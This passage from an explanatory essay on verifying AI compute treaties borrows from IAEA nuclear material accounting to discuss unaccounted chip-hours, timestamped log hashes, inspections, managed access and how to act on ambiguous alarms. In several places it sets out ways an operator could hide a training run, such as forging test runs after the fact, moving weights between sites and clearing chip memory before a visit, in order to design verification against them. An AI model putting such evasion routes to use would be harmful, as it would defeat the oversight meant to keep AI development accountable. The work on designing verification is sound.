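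The best remedy is to stop the line, remove the dust and weigh it, but even that can fail to account for the missing material. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board describes a 1969 case in which more than 40 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. Staff flushed and inspected all the vessels, sumps and catch basins but recovered less than a tenth of it.

### Waste water, decay and a leak

Tokai also had a reprocessing plant, where Japan reported a plutonium shortfall in 2003. An official quoted in Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* presumed that 94 kg had dissolved unmeasured into waste water, and said that another 29 kg had decayed into a different element. He suggested that more might have stuck to fuel tubes or gone into waste waiting to be solidified in glass. The estimate of how much plutonium the plant had extracted might also have been wrong. The ministry denied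 that anyone had illegally removed plutonium.

The explanation for the 29 kg attributed to decay is much stronger than the one for the 94 kg attributed to waste. Decay follows a known law, so an inspector who knows the plutonium's composition and age can recalculate the loss. An operator with complete books would have subtracted it before calculating the MUF. The IAEA also lets operators remove waste from the books, but only as a "measured discard", which requires a measurement or an estimate based on measurements. The 94 kg, nearly twelve significant quantities, had no such measurement. Once a plant has discharged waste water or mixed it with other waste, nobody can measure what it contained.

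The Thorp leak, discovered in 2005 after going unnoticed for months, was a real loss from the process, though not a theft. Staff see a non-zero balance every period, nearly always for innocent reasons, so they can easily mistake a real loss for measurement error. In the 1960s, a fuel plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for all its highly enriched uranium, and people still dispute whether the missing material was lost in processing or taken.

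### From discrepancy to non-compliance

The IAEA has separate terms for records that disagree, a situation that might indicate diversion, and a broken obligation.

| Term | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | The operator's records disagree with one another, with the state's reports or with what inspectors observe | The operator and the state explain it, and inspectors check the explanation |
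| Anomaly | An unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that prevents the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about the state | Further questions and measurements, possibly a special inspection |
| Non-compliance | The state has violated its safeguards agreement | The IAEA's Board of Governors can act under the agency's statute |

A case does not have to pass through all three. The IAEA classifies a significant inventory difference as a possible anomaly straight away. Other possible anomalies involve no missing material, such as refusing inspectors access, tampering with their equipment or failing to follow agreed measurement standards. The list also includes the inability to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", so hold-up that nobody can measure well enough might qualify even at a plant whose operator is honest.

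Inspectors may check possible causes of the MUF during routine inspections, but the standard agreement limits their access to the plant's records and agreed points in the plant. If the state's explanations and the routine inspections do not provide enough information, the IAEA can call for a special inspection. It must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement for access to further places or information. The IAEA also reports to the state, usually within 60 days of an inspection, listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved.

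A finding of non-compliance is a judgement about what a state did, and the definition of non-compliance doesn't specify any quantity of missing material. The statistical test can start the inquiry that leads to a finding. However, a state can violate its agreement by shutting inspectors out of a plant whose books balance, and 70 kg missing from a plant's books may be dust in the glove boxes rather than diverted material.

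That judgement may come too late to prevent harm. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium oxide into metal parts for a weapon takes one to three weeks if the necessary facilities are ready, and that plutonium already in metal form takes seven to ten days. The first report on an inspection is allowed 60 days, which is longer than either estimate. Compute leaves even less time to respond, because a trained model can be used immediately and copied to another country within hours.

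### What a past computation leaves behind

With no stock to measure again, an inspector who finds a compute discrepancy depends on whatever evidence somebody kept.

Suppose the site with 1,000 chips has 36,000 unaccounted chip-hours in March. When the inspector asks about them in May, the operator says they were test runs that crashed and produces the records. Re-execution can confirm that the records describe a real computation, but not that it took place in March. The operator might have run the tests in April, after learning of the discrepancy, to have something to show.

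The inspector therefore needs proof of when each record was made. The IAEA uses "mailbox declarations" for a related purpose. The operator of a fuel plant might send each day's receipts, shipments and material in process to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare these entries with what they find. A data centre could deposit a daily list of its jobs, including the failed ones, with hashes of the code, settings and logs. A record that matches a hash from March must have existed in March. This prevents the operator from tailoring an explanation to a gap the inspector has already found, but it does not prove that the job ran in March, because the operator could have prepared the files in advance.

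Without such hashes, an operator could forge an explanation for March by running 36,000 chip-hours of tests in April, but this would leave a gap of the same size in April's balance unless the operator used chips the inspector does not know about. The IAEA faces a similar problem when plants "borrow" material from one another so that inspectors count it twice, so it inspects the plants at the same time or within a short period. For computing, the inspector would have to close the balances of all the operator's sites for the same dates and keep checking later months while the inquiry into March continues.

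Records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. The *SciCheck* scheme saves storage by deleting most checkpoints, but an inspector who has doubts later cannot choose a different segment to examine. At Tokai, six years passed between the start of operations and the public dispute, and keeping every checkpoint that long would be expensive. A sensible compromise would be to keep everything until the inspector has accepted the month's balance, and only hashes, logs and a random selection of checkpoints after that.

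A discrepancy can appear even when every job was declared. The 72,000 chip-hours apparently missing from the honest training run came from a wrong assumption about its MFU. The inspector can correct that assumption by timing part of the job on the site's own chips. An operator with something to hide would want this test to run slowly, so the inspector must require the original code and settings, checked against their hashes, and the original clock speed. The inspector can no longer run the test once the operator has replaced the chips or the software.

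Finding the stored weights of a large model that matches no declared run would be strong evidence of a violation. Not finding any would be only weak evidence of compliance, since the operator can copy the weights to another site and erase the originals.

Sensor records can distinguish between some explanations. A power record can test a claim that the chips were idle, and the pattern of the current might show whether supposed test runs resembled training. Both checks require sensors that were already in place in March, because sensors installed after the alarm record only later months.

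### Witnesses and surprise visits

Staff may remember details that the machines did not log. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their layers of verification, and consider both relatively simple to set up and well precedented. If engineers really used 36,000 chip-hours on crashed tests, several of them should be able to describe separately what failed and when, and inspectors can compare their accounts with the deposited logs. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective either method is, because interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie, and whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A hidden run that reuses the code and staff of a declared one might need very few accomplices.

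Intelligence agencies could also contribute evidence, but Baker and colleagues note that other parties would find it harder to verify. An accused state could dismiss it as made up, and the accuser might be unwilling to reveal how it got the evidence.

Surprise visits are more useful for catching a violation in progress than for explaining an old one. For routine inspections under the standard agreement, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week elsewhere. It may carry out some inspections without notice. In states that have accepted the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement, inspectors already on a site for certain other visits can also get access to further places there at two hours' notice.

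These periods suit material that is hard to move. In 24 hours, the site with 100,000 H100s could perform 3.4 × 10^24 operations at an MFU of 40 per cent, more than three times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Alternatively, the operator could stop the job and clear the chips' memory in minutes. A visit could reveal what was running only if something, such as Shavit's firmware, had copied or hashed the memory before the operator knew inspectors were coming. Unannounced visits would still be useful for counting chips and looking for unmetered power cables, because both take longer to remove.

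### How much must the operator reveal?

Weighing a can of plutonium reveals little about how the plant works, but checking a computation can require the operator's model, code and training data, which may be the most valuable things it owns. To clear itself, an honest operator may therefore have to show inspectors the information its rivals would most like to steal.

One way the IAEA protects secrets is to draw a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step in the process, so that inspectors can account for the material without studying the step itself. This works because plutonium that goes in has to come out or stay inside. The method does not transfer to compute, because the electricity and data that cross the boundary of a group of chips do not determine how many operations took place inside.

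The other arrangement, managed access, is more promising. Under the additional protocol, a state can ask for restrictions that protect commercial secrets or information useful for making weapons. The restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is needed to provide credible assurance, including resolving an inconsistency. In some cases, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

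For a data centre, a trusted cluster that reveals only whether the operator passed, as in Shavit's design, should be enough for most routine checks. It may not be enough after an alarm, when the inspector wants to know why a job used so many chip-hours or whether its code contains useless calculations. Someone may then have to read the code. A small group of reviewers accepted by both sides could do this on the operator's premises, without being able to take copies away.

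These disclosures add to f, the operator's loss from a false alarm. If every alarm led to foreign experts reading the operator's code, f could become large enough to make compliance unattractive. A rival state that took part in inspections might even welcome false alarms. Fixed rules, rather than the inspector's discretion, should therefore determine when the most intrusive checks apply, and less intrusive checks should come first. But an operator that could refuse every check by citing confidentiality could easily hide a violation. The operator can reasonably be allowed to negotiate how the inspector sees the evidence, but not to withhold it.

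### Acting on an unclear result

Some discrepancies will remain after all this. How much suspicion an unexplained alarm justifies depends largely on how often honest operators can explain theirs.

Consider again the 100,000-chip site, where the yearly test detects a hidden run of 10^26 operations with a probability of 48 per cent and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that one site-year in 100 includes such a run. Only about 9 per cent of alarms are then real. Now suppose that an inquiry follows each alarm, and that 30 per cent of violators manage to give a convincing false explanation. (The one in 100 and the 30 per cent are invented.)

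| Share of honest operators who can explain a false alarm | Chance that an unexplained alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 99% | 87% |

Only the honest operators' records improve from row to row; the test and the violators stay the same. A missing explanation is weak evidence of a violation if half of the honest operators cannot explain a false alarm, but strong evidence if nearly all of them can. Good records therefore both protect honest operators and expose dishonest ones, which is a reason to pay for storing them.

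A 40 per cent chance of a violation warrants a response but doesn't justify severe penalties. The inspector could respond with measures that are easy to reverse and that make the next balance more informative, such as extra sensors, a locked clock speed or a larger sample of re-executed segments. The inspector should also add the unexplained amount to a running total, as in a cumulative MUF. Writing off 36,000 chip-hours every month would leave 432,000 unaccounted for after a year.

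Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification mechanisms that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Joint approval matters most when the evidence is unclear. If one state could switch off another's chips on its own, and did so over alarms that had a 40 per cent chance of being real, it would be wrong 60 per cent of the time. But joint approval could also let an ally of the accused state block action when the evidence was strong.

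An operator that refuses to cooperate leaves the inspector without the evidence for either conclusion. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and also define it as a separate procedural violation. The procedural rule is easier to apply fairly because nobody has to decide what the chips were doing. The same approach would work for missing records. If an operator deposits a hash in March and cannot produce the matching file in May, the inspector may never learn whether a disk failed or somebody erased the evidence, but can still establish that the operator broke its duty to keep the file.
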